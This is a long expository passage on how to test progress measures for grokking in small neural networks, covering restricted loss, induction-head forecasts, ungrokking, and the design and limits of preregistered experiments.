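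Varying the amount of training data would allow a similar test of restricted loss. Nanda and colleagues found that the modular-addition network grokked when it trained on 30 to 50 per cent of the pairs. With 60 per cent or more it generalised at once, and with 10 or 20 per cent it did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. If restricted loss falls before test loss because leftover memorisation hides a growing circuit, the lead should shrink as the training set grows and vanish when the network generalises at once. A team could write down that prediction beforehand and check it at several training-set sizes.

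### New tasks and architectures

The mechanism claim has been tested much more broadly than the formation claim. Besides the five original runs, Nanda and colleagues analysed 27 networks that generalised, varying the amount of data, the modulus, the number of layers and the type of regularisation. For 20 of the 21 trained with weight decay, cosines at the key frequencies explained at least 84 per cent of the variance in the logits. For the other, which was trained on 80 per cent of the pairs, they explained 64 per cent. The figure was also low for three networks regularised with light dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, at 71 to 74 per cent.

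These results make it unlikely that the Fourier structure was peculiar to one run. They are less decisive about the exact algorithm, because 84 per cent is not far above the 81 per cent that the formula would reach in a pure pizza network. They also describe only finished networks. The team offers much less evidence about gradual formation outside the original set-up. One example is the excluded loss of a single two-layer network, which changed fairly smoothly before grokking.

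The team also had to search for settings that produce grokking at all. With a modulus of 53, networks never generalised at the original weight decay of 1, but they grokked at 5. With a modulus of 401, they generalised immediately at all six weight decays the team tried. This kind of search does not weaken the claim about the finished networks, but it would inflate a progress measure's success rate if researchers kept searching until they found a setting in which the measure changed before the networks generalised.

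A signal that precedes grokking on every seed can still fail on a new architecture. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* tracked how evenly a transformer's internal activity was spread over independent directions. With ten seeds and three tasks in modular arithmetic, this quantity fell below 0.609 before grokking every time, by 1,020 steps on average. It also collapsed in simpler networks without attention, but those networks did not grok, so a signal fixed after the transformer runs would have given false alarms on them. The threshold also rose to 0.655 when transformers learned to combine permutations, so an alarm set at 0.609 would have come later on that task, or not at all.

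The other measures lost accuracy too. The alarm that Wang and colleagues designed for modular addition also went off on modular multiplication, but it gave less warning, and it failed in some settings, including one that used half the table as training data. When Truong and colleagues added other moduli to the test of their formula, the average error rose to 23.3 per cent over 46 runs, and for modulus 53 alone it was 67 per cent. They also report an error of 18.0 per cent after adding eight runs of a network without attention. They describe this as generalisation across architectures, but four of the ten calibration runs had used the same type of network, so the architecture was not new.

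The delay formula would also fail on the parity task where restricted loss failed, because the formula assumes that the weights shrink steadily. In 30 runs, Lin and Wang found that the overall size of the weights stayed within about 4 per cent of its starting value for nearly the whole plateau, and began a lasting decline only around the time that test loss improved.

### Choosing runs, and keeping the ones that fail

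These 30 runs came from 1,000 that Lin and Wang had screened for a long plateau and a sharp rise. By the end of training, 177 had reached 95 per cent test accuracy, and 105 of those qualified. The team analysed the first 30 in order of seed, so they could not pick the most favourable ones. On a second task, sparse parity, only 24 of 508 networks qualified, partly because the team also excluded any whose test accuracy dipped during the rise. On modular addition they used 16 seeds without screening, since grokking was consistently clear.

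This selection suited their experiments with weight decay, but it would not suit a test of an early-warning signal. Suppose a measure gives a signal in 90 per cent of the 177 successful runs. If it also gives one in half of the 823 other runs, success follows only 28 per cent of its signals. If it gives one in 5 per cent of those runs, success follows 79 per cent of its signals. A researcher who looked only at successful runs would see the same 90 per cent in both cases.

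Selecting runs with long plateaus can also lengthen the lead. Lin and Wang required a plateau of at least 5,000 epochs, so a signal at a random moment during the plateau would have a median lead of 2,500 epochs or more. A test of the measure should therefore compare its lead with the leads of random alarms in the same runs.

The failed runs also have to resemble the successful ones. Wang and colleagues compared their residual with a much simpler measure, the overall size of the weights. Over 22 runs, the largest size reached during training separated grokking runs from the rest with an AUROC of 0.98, while the largest residual scored 0.41, slightly worse than guessing. But grokking in their set-up depended largely on the strength of weight decay, which also shrinks the weights. The size of the weights may therefore have only reflected the weight decay setting, which a researcher could look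 up without examining the network. When the team used the two measures as alarms, with thresholds chosen to give similar false-alarm rates, the residual detected three of four grokking runs in advance and the size of the weights detected none.

The 823 unsuccessful parity networks would make a better comparison group, because they differed from the successful ones only by seed. A signal that separated the two groups early would have to reflect something that happened during training.

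Nanda and colleagues show one failed run for modular addition. Excluded loss gave no false alarm in that run, but the test was rather easy. The run had no weight decay, so there was little pressure to abandon memorisation, and both the gradual account and a sudden one imply that excluded loss should stay low in a network that never forms the circuit. A harder test would be a network that had the usual weight decay and began to form the circuit but never generalised.

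Whether a run counts as never generalising also depends on how long researchers wait. The test counted a run as a failure if it had not generalised by step 6,000, but in the set-up that Wang and colleagues used, some networks without weight decay generalised only after more than 500,000 steps. An alarm in such a run would be false under the 6,000-step limit but might be correct under a limit of a million steps. Researchers should fix the time limit along with the threshold, since either can change the false-alarm rate.

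Failed runs have no finished circuit from which to read the key frequencies. Excluding them for that reason would remove every possible false alarm, so the rule for choosing frequencies has to work on any checkpoint, whether or not the run later succeeds.

### New phenomena

The most demanding test is to derive a behaviour that nobody has reported and then look for it. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) did this in *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency*. Their account assumes that a network can fit its training examples with either of two circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. The generalising circuit forms more slowly but is more efficient, producing larger logits for the same overall weight size. Weight decay therefore gradually favours the generalising circuit, and the network groks.

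The new behaviours follow from one more assumption, that a memorising circuit needs more weight for every extra training example, while a rule for adding numbers needs the same amount however many examples there are. Nanda and colleagues had already noted, while speculating about the causes of grokking, that the two amounts must cross at some training set size. Varma and colleagues worked out what should happen near and below that size.

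Suppose, for illustration, that memorising costs one unit of squared weight per example and that the generalising circuit costs 1,000 units. The main modular-addition run had about 3,830 training pairs, so generalising was much cheaper. Two things should then happen with smaller training sets:

- **Ungrokking.** If a network has already grokked and training continues on only 500 of the pairs, memorising becomes the cheaper solution. Weight decay should now favour it, and test accuracy should fall.
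- **Semi-grokking.** With about 1,000 pairs, neither circuit has a clear advantage. The network may settle on a mixture of the two, so that test accuracy rises late and stops well short of 100 per cent.

Varma and colleagues tested this on small transformers that add modulo 113. They first checked the assumption about efficiency by comparing networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorised, with networks that relied on the generalising circuit. Memorising became less efficient as the training set grew, but generalising did not. They then took networks that had grokked and continued training them on smaller sets. Below a critical size, the networks stopped generalising. Final accuracy changed sharply around that size and depended little on the strength of weight decay. The theory implies this too, because stronger weight decay speeds up the change without altering which circuit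 is more efficient. Semi-grokking was harder to produce, and only a few runs showed it clearly.

Ungrokking is strong evidence because rival accounts give little reason to expect it. Every remaining training example still fits the rule that the network had learned, so the network is not losing an old skill by learning a new one, as neural networks often do. If it had found the rule by a lucky random search, training on fewer examples would not make it lose the rule. The ungrokking runs also could not have shaped the theory, because Varma and colleagues derived the effect before anyone had trained them.

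Later results support part of this account and narrow it. The networks that stopped grokking when Truong and colleagues switched off weight decay fit the account well. Those with constant *V* are a less direct test, because an already tiny training loss leaves little pressure to change circuits. Other work casts doubt on the overall size of the weights as a general measure of efficiency. Lin and Wang discuss experiments by Junior and colleagues (2025) in which other kinds of regularisation, favouring solutions with few non-zero weights or with a simpler matrix structure, also produced grokking. Generalisation could then improve without the weights shrinking overall. The idea of competing solutions might still hold if efficiency depended on whatever the regularisation penalises, but that is a broader hypothesis than the one Varma and colleagues tested.

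Grokking can also happen without a neural network. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* cites work by Mallinar and colleagues (2025), who observed grokking on modular arithmetic using a method that compares examples by learned features and uses no gradient descent. They proved that, under certain conditions, the features implement Fourier multiplication. This extends the claim about the algorithm to a very different kind of learner, but an explanation based on weight decay acting on two circuits does not apply to it as it stands.

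Varma and colleagues forecast test accuracy and efficiency, so their success does not confirm restricted loss. But ungrokking would be an unusually clean test of the measure, because the network has already grokked before the test begins. Researchers could read off its key frequencies then and freeze them together with the formula. Both the path of the curve and its endpoint would be uncertain in advance. If weight decay breaks down the generalising circuit, restricted loss should rise back towards 4.73, its value in an untrained network, as test accuracy falls. If the circuit survives but a growing memorised solution outweighs it, restricted loss should stay low while test accuracy falls.

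## Preregistering a test of a progress measure

Suppose a team runs this ungrokking test, and restricted loss rises from almost zero to 1.5 instead of returning to 4.73. The test is much weaker if the team waits until after seeing the curve to decide whether that counts as the circuit breaking down. Preregistration means publishing a dated record of the hypothesis, the measure and the pass rule before the data exist. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) adds that researchers should follow the plan as closely as they can and report any departures from it.

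Held-out runs and a frozen measure stop the test data from shaping the measure. Registration also fixes in advance what counts as passing. Before Nanda and colleagues' four repeat runs, for example, nobody had said how far or how early restricted loss needed to fall. Registration also makes failures visible. A team could test three frozen measures on new seeds and publish only the one that succeeded, without stating anything false. If all three were publicly registered, a reader could ask what happened to the other two.

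Most experience with preregistration comes from psychology. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, describes a large project that repeated published psychology studies. Statistically significant results appeared in 97 per cent of the original studies but only 36 per cent of the repeats. Preregistered studies have since tended to report smaller effects and more null results. We would expect this if preregistration reduces selective reporting, but researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

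### What to register

Several of the following points come from Howe's *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, which reports a long series of registered tests on small networks. Howe learned some of these points by first getting them wrong.

- **The event.** State the accuracy that counts as success and how many checks in a row must reach it. Howe twice defined the event as reaching half of a run's own maximum, and outliers broke the rule both times. A fixed level avoids this.
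- **The measure.** The formula should use nothing from later in the run, which rules out key frequencies read from the finished network.
- **The threshold.** Give the value that counts as a signal and the number of checkpoints that must pass it.
- **The runs.** List the seeds, settings and training budget, and include runs that can never generalise, since an alarm in one of those is always false.
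- **The minimum lead.** Without one, a lead of a single checkpoint would count.
- **The false-alarm cap.** Howe allows alarms in at most 5 per cent of failing runs, and requires at least five such runs in every part of the data, after once fitting a rule with only one.
- **Simple baselines.** The measure should be compared with training loss, the size of the weights and an alarm that goes off at the same epoch in every run.
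- **Rival predictions.** Write down what each rival mechanism implies, including where it implies the same result.
- **Pilot history.** Vaccaro asks researchers to disclose how many versions they tried first, which readers need in order to judge the penalty for selection.
- **Deviations.** Say in advance how crashed runs will count. Mahale kept a file that allowed only additions, and recorded whether each change came before or after the affected result was known.

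It should also be possible for the measure to fail each pass rule. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical tests for a complete explanation of a small transformer. In one, the network's outputs differed from the explanation by 1.74 times the permitted amount, a failure that was hard to dismiss because the limit was fixed. But McCann acknowledges that the other three tests were bound to succeed on the network the explanation came from. One compared the weights with a rewritten copy of themselves, and in the other two the prediction and the measurement were mathematically identical. Similarly, the measure could not fail a rule that restricted loss must end near zero if the team took the frequencies from the finished network.

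### A worked registration for modular addition

A registration for the modular-addition network could look like this. The numbers are illustrative, and a team would first check them on the five runs that Nanda and colleagues already examined.

1. **Hypothesis:** a Fourier circuit grows gradually, starting well over 1,000 epochs before test accuracy jumps.
2. **Runs:** 20 new seeds with the original settings (modulus 113, 30 per cent of the pairs, weight decay 1, 40,000 epochs) and a checkpoint every 100 epochs.
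3. **Event:** the first of two checkpoints in a row with at least 90 per cent test accuracy.
4. **Measure:** restricted loss, using the five frequencies that are largest in the logits of that same checkpoint.
5. **Signal:** the first of two checkpoints in a row with restricted loss below 3. Memorisation alone might lower it to about 4.2.
6. **Lead:** the signal must come at least 1,000 epochs before the event in at least 16 of the 20 runs. A run with no signal or no event counts as a failure.
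7. **False alarms:** the signal may appear in at most one of 20 further runs. Ten of these train on random answers, which no rule fits, and ten train on only a tenth of the correct table, which was too little for Nanda and colleagues' network to generalise in 40,000 epochs.
8. **Timing:** across the 20 main runs, the rank correlation between the epoch of the signal and the epoch of the event must exceed 0.45. A rank correlation is 1 if the runs come in the same order on both counts and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

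If the runs are independent, the binomial distribution gives the probability of passing the lead rule:

| How often the measure leads by 1,000 epochs | Probability of at least 16 leads in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

The first row is realistic for an arbitrary measure, since Golwala's three signals led in 46 per cent of cases. A measure that leads 90 per cent of the time is about 160 times as likely to pass as one that leads half the time. The weaker measure is about 23 times as likely to fail, so the test would be informative either way. If the runs are not independent, these figures overstate how informative the test is. For example, a measure might lead in every run or in none because of how it is built. If both are equally likely, it passes half the time.

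The lead rule is not enough by itself. If the networks grok at around epoch 10,000, an alarm at a random earlier epoch comes at least 1,000 epochs early nine times out of ten, so it passes as often as an excellent measure. The other two rules are meant to catch random alarms, which also go off in networks that never generalise and whose timing is unrelated to when a particular network groks. With 20 runs, two unrelated sets of times reach a rank correlation of 0.45 by chance only about one time in 40.

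A measure that goes off in half of all failing runs would almost never pass the false-alarm rule. One with a 20 per cent false-alarm rate would pass about 7 per cent of the time, but one with a 5 per cent rate would still fail about a quarter of the time. The only way to reduce both kinds of error is to train more failing networks.

The registration should also state what the result cannot show. If the circuit forms suddenly, the signal should come less than 1,000 epochs before the event in most runs, so the lead rule tests whether the circuit forms gradually or suddenly. A pass would not show whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. To test that as well, the team would have to register a prediction for a measure that distinguishes the two, such as distance irrelevance.

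### Howe's registered forecasts

Howe began with 466 grokking runs from earlier experiments on modular arithmetic and handwritten digit recognition. Some runs used altered training to speed up or delay grokking by a factor of up to about 100.

One encouraging result came from an alarm that combined several signals. On held-out seeds it gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60 per cent of the delay before grokking. On new, registered runs the warning was 18,000 steps, well above the required minimum of 5,200. But when Howe fitted the alarm only to ordinary runs and tested it on the altered ones, most of its advantage disappeared. The alterations had changed the features that suppressed false alarms.

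The modular-arithmetic runs were even harder. No alarm warned of grokking in these runs while keeping false alarms under the 5 per cent cap, because some networks that could not generalise showed more signs of progress than successful ones did before their jump. The false-alarm rule may therefore be the hardest part of the worked registration to pass.

The spectral indicator with the 34,200-step lead also came from this grokking work. It failed a confirmation test that Howe had registered. The indicator responded to the alterations in training and also gave false alarms on new runs that could not generalise. Without the test, its long lead would probably have been the main result for grokking.

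#### Forecasting induction heads

Howe then turned to induction heads, which are attention heads that help language models continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Anna Smith" and later "Anna" again, an induction head raises the score of "Smith" as the next word. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which marks each word with the word before it. The induction head can then find the position marked "Anna" and copy the word there. Because the previous-token head forms first, its formation might indicate when induction will follow.

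For the main test, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only by seed, on an artificial language with many repeated passages. The event, a clear advantage in predicting repeated text, came between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe also trained 15 networks that could not develop induction. Ten trained on a version of the language with no repetition, and five had only one layer, which is too few for the two-step mechanism.

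The signal was the point at which the previous-token head's score reached 0.10. Its timing had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the event's timing, and it came a median of 975 steps before the event, about 15 per cent of training. The signal produced no false alarms in the 15 blocked networks.

A simple rule based on training loss had the same rank correlation, 0.977, although its threshold came from a search that used the results. But its median lead was only 50 steps, so it detected the change almost as it happened. Howe had registered rank correlation as the only basis for comparing the two, so by that criterion the previous-token head did not beat the loss rule. The paper reports that failure and then argues that correlation and lead should be considered together. The argument is convincing, but the original registration shows that it came after the result.

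#### New settings and a language built to mislead

Next, Howe froze the whole rule. Under this rule, induction should appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the score reaches 0.10. The first test used a wider network and a language with less repetition. Induction appeared within the interval in all 10 runs, and seven would have been enough to pass. The second test used a new language with different word-to-word probabilities, and induction appeared within the interval in nine of 10 runs. The six blocked runs that accompanied these tests produced no false alarms.

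These tests were still easy for the signal to pass, because in both languages the previous-token head had little use except for induction. Howe therefore built a language in which knowing the previous word helps to predict the next one even without repetition, and registered the prediction that the bare signal would fail. As predicted, it gave false alarms in all 10 blocked runs. The paper also reports two earlier attempts at such a language that did not work.

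The signal tracked the growth of the previous-token head, which can grow for reasons unrelated to induction. Howe had also fixed in advance a combined alarm that required the network to show some copying ability at the same check. It gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs and a median of 1,900 steps' warning in 10 successful ones. Altogether, the appropriate alarm did not go off in 33 blocked runs. That is good, but an alarm with a true false-alarm rate of 9 per cent would still produce no false alarms in 33 runs about 4 per cent of the time.

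One could set a similar trap for modular addition by replacing half of the answers in the table with random ones. The Fourier circuit would help with the other half, but test accuracy could not rise much above 50 per cent. If restricted loss, scored against the true sums, fell in these networks, that would be a false alarm for a researcher trying to forecast grokking, but a success for one testing whether the measure follows the circuit.

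#### From accommodation to prediction

The fixed interval of 825 to 1,125 steps between signal and event held only under the original training settings. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap grew by a factor of 2.27. Halving the number of examples per step had nearly the same effect. Howe then looked back over 80 runs and noticed a simpler pattern. The signal came about 84 per cent of the way to the event, so the event should occur at about 1.19 times the step of the signal.

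This was accommodation, since the pattern came from the 80 runs. So Howe fixed an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the signal, registered it, and then trained five networks with a new learning rate. All five events fell inside the interval, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the step of the signal. For those five runs, the law was predictive in the philosophers' sense, although it had not changed since it was fitted to the other 80.

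The five successes add moderate support. If the law held for only half of such runs, it would still succeed in five out of five about 3 per cent of the time. The test used a new learning rate, but the learning rate had already varied among the 80 runs, and nobody has explained why the proportion is 84 per cent. The networks were also tiny, and induction is unusual because researchers already knew of a component that forms before it. Nobody has yet registered a comparable forecast from restricted loss for modular addition.

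### Circuit studies that label their later analyses

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) registered 42 predictions about small language models that learn a rule and then lose it. One model, for example, correctly preferred "she" to "he" after openings such as "Sue cried because" in 94 per cent of test sentences by step 925, but in almost none by step 3,500. Of the 42 predictions, 22 passed and 12 failed. The other eight could not be scored because a registered check had shown that the measurement or the experiment was unsound. Li and Sreedhar report these eight rather than leaving them out or counting them as successes. They also trained networks from three further seeds, which they have left unexamined for a later replication.

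One of the successful predictions resembles a claim about a progress measure. The measure was the average difference between the log-probabilities of "she" and "he", and the prediction was that it would cross zero as the rule collapsed. In the two runs with a valid measurement, it crossed within 100 steps of the collapse. This is weaker evidence about a mechanism than it seems, because the behavioural test also compares "she" with "he", on other sentences, and registering a prediction in advance does not make it a risky one.

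In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied which components of Mamba respond to boundaries such as the start of a text. Mamba is a type of language model that carries a compressed summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier word. Jiang and Zhang preregistered the prediction that at least three of four existing metrics would pick out roughly the same components as their own method, with an overlap above 0.4. The overlaps were 0.07 to 0.15.

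They did not preregister the test that produced their most striking result. In the larger of two models, they found a second set of 254 heads that shared only 13 with the first, yet removing it did at least as much damage. According to an appendix, this comparison was one of several controls they added during revision. The result is still good evidence that the first set was not the only important one, since it comes from direct ablations with random sets for comparison. But they had not specified in advance what would count against it.

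Dividing work into registered and unregistered can be too coarse. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) uses four labels. "Pre-registered" means that the thresholds were frozen before the run. "Rule before running" means that the analysis was thought of later, but its interpretation was written down before its result. "Exploratory" analyses had a decision rule in the code but no frozen registration, and "pilot" runs had no decision rule. The second label would suit someone who wants to compute a new measure on Nanda and colleagues' old checkpoints, because the measure's values are still unknown even though the runs already exist.

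### Objections and replies

**Researchers can secretly run the test before they register it.** This is a serious problem for small networks, since training one takes very little compute. Howe used a single graphics card for the whole programme. In *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), both pilot experiments ran and both verdicts were written within about 15 minutes. A team could run the 20 seeds, see that the measure passes and then register the result as a prediction. Psychologists call this PARKing, short for "preregistering after results are known" (FORRT, *PARKing*). Ikeda, Xu and colleagues (2019) deliberately used eight questionable practices in a preregistered study and obtained statistically meaningful support for an ad hoc hypothesis.

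The best reply is to make the test runs impossible to preview. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah propose this for research that uses language models to label data in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026). The researcher registers the analysis and then has to run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested the idea with settings that produced false results on existing models. With the next model, the false result disappeared in about 73 per cent of cases on each of two tasks. In their own registered test, six of the seven settings that had produced a false result on the previous model did not produce one on the new model.

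Researchers could do the same with training checkpoints that another laboratory has yet to release. But this would be a poor test of seed-by-seed timing, because induction appeared at the same point in all five of the public series of checkpoints that Howe examined from the Pythia family of language models. For small networks, it is better to derive the seeds from a public random number published after the registration, such as a lottery draw. The team can then preview as many other runs as it likes, because those are just more design runs. A measure that leads half the time will still have only a 0.6 per cent chance of passing the lead rule.

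The remaining loophole is to register many useless measures and mention only the one that passes. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes the lead rule is about 45 per cent. Readers can detect this only if the registry is public and shows every registration by the same team.

**Time stamps on the researchers' own systems are weak evidence of when a registration was written.** Howe published the registrations in a public code repository but did not use an independent registry. The registration for *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) has a freeze time exact to the second, but only in a private repository. The paper also prints a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits the text. Readers can use the hash to check that a copy matches the original, but someone could also calculate it after the experiment. The compression study calls its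 repository date an "immutable mark", which is too strong because the software that records such dates lets the author set them.

*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) more candidly lists the local file times of 16 registration documents as "a record, not as proof", and notes that depositing the files now cannot show when they were written. Such records still help, since they commit honest researchers to a plan and make a false account harder to construct. But there is little reason to rely on them, because independent registries such as OSF and AsPredicted date a document when it arrives, and depositing it takes a few minutes.

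**Exploration may suffer.** Nanda and colleagues found their algorithm by exploring the weights, and a researcher who had to announce every measure in advance might miss something that unexpected. Registration still allows exploration. Howe found the proportional law by looking through old runs, and Jiang and Zhang found their second set of heads during revision. The main risk is that reviewers may dismiss any result labelled exploratory. Rubin and Donkin (2022), in *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*, also warn that a public commitment can itself bias a researcher, and that an unplanned analysis is sometimes better when an experiment has not gone to plan.

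Rubin and Donkin accept that a result cannot support a hypothesis if it is part of the argument for that hypothesis. But they say we can check this by reading the argument, whenever it was written. If the argument doesn't include the result, the result is use-novel, even if it inspired the researcher. On this view, the early values of restricted loss can count as evidence without preregistration, because the case for the formula is based on the finished network and doesn't include those values.

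This answer works well for the formula but less well for thresholds and the choice among measures, because papers often give no argument for these. Even a paper that gives a sensible reason for a threshold of 3 may omit that 2 and 4 gave worse results. The published reasoning would not be circular, but the reader would still see only the best of three attempts.

Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper’s philosophy*, goes further. Popper measured the severity of a test by how much more probable the evidence is with the hypothesis than on background knowledge alone:

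severity = P(evidence, given hypothesis and background) / P(evidence, given background)

This ratio doesn't depend on how the researcher chose the hypothesis or the evidence, so a registration cannot make it easier to assess. Mayo's version of severity takes into account the whole procedure, including any selection, and Rubin grants that registration may help in assessing it. But he argues that the benefit is lost if researchers are allowed to depart from the plan whenever the data seem to require it, because nobody then knows how often the procedure would pass a false hypothesis.

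Suppose the team in the worked registration may discard up to two runs as abnormal and needs leads in 80 per cent of the rest. By discarding two failures, it could pass with 15 leads among the original 20 runs instead of 16. The chance that a measure which leads half the time passes would then rise from 0.6 to 2.1 per cent. This chance can be calculated only because the number of discards is limited. The team should therefore define "abnormal" in advance, in terms that do not involve the measure, and report the result of the registered analysis alongside any revised one.

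### Reporting every reasonable analysis

Mahale proposes running all the defensible analyses, rather than committing to one, and reporting how many agree. Readers then don't have to verify when an analysis was chosen or trust the researcher's account of it, and they can see how much the result depends on the choice of analysis. Vaccaro tested whether language models' estimates drift towards a number mentioned beforehand, using 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other choices. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have registered one of these combinations in good faith, passed the test and drawn a conclusion that most of the others contradict.

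This approach also has weaknesses. Somebody has to decide which analyses are reasonable, and can do so after seeing the results. If all the measures share an artefact, they will agree for the wrong reason. Mahale limited the first problem by using only published options, but concedes that the list covered one software library and left out at least one defensible method. Running more analyses on the same networks also cannot show whether the result holds for new ones.

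Mahale combined the two approaches by registering the whole list of analyses in advance. Mahale also had a draft abstract ready for each of the two possible outcomes, so that neither could be presented as a surprise. Even the most lenient version of the registered standard for a usable explanation required at least 80 per cent of the analyses to support the same statement. The most common statement reached about half that share.

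The same combination would suit modular addition, because computing another measure on a saved checkpoint takes much less work than training the networks. A team could register ten measures with three thresholds each, name one of the 30 resulting tests as the main test, and run all 30 on the same 20 new seeds and 20 failing runs. If the main test passed but only four of the other 29 did, readers would know that the lead depended heavily on the choice of measure.
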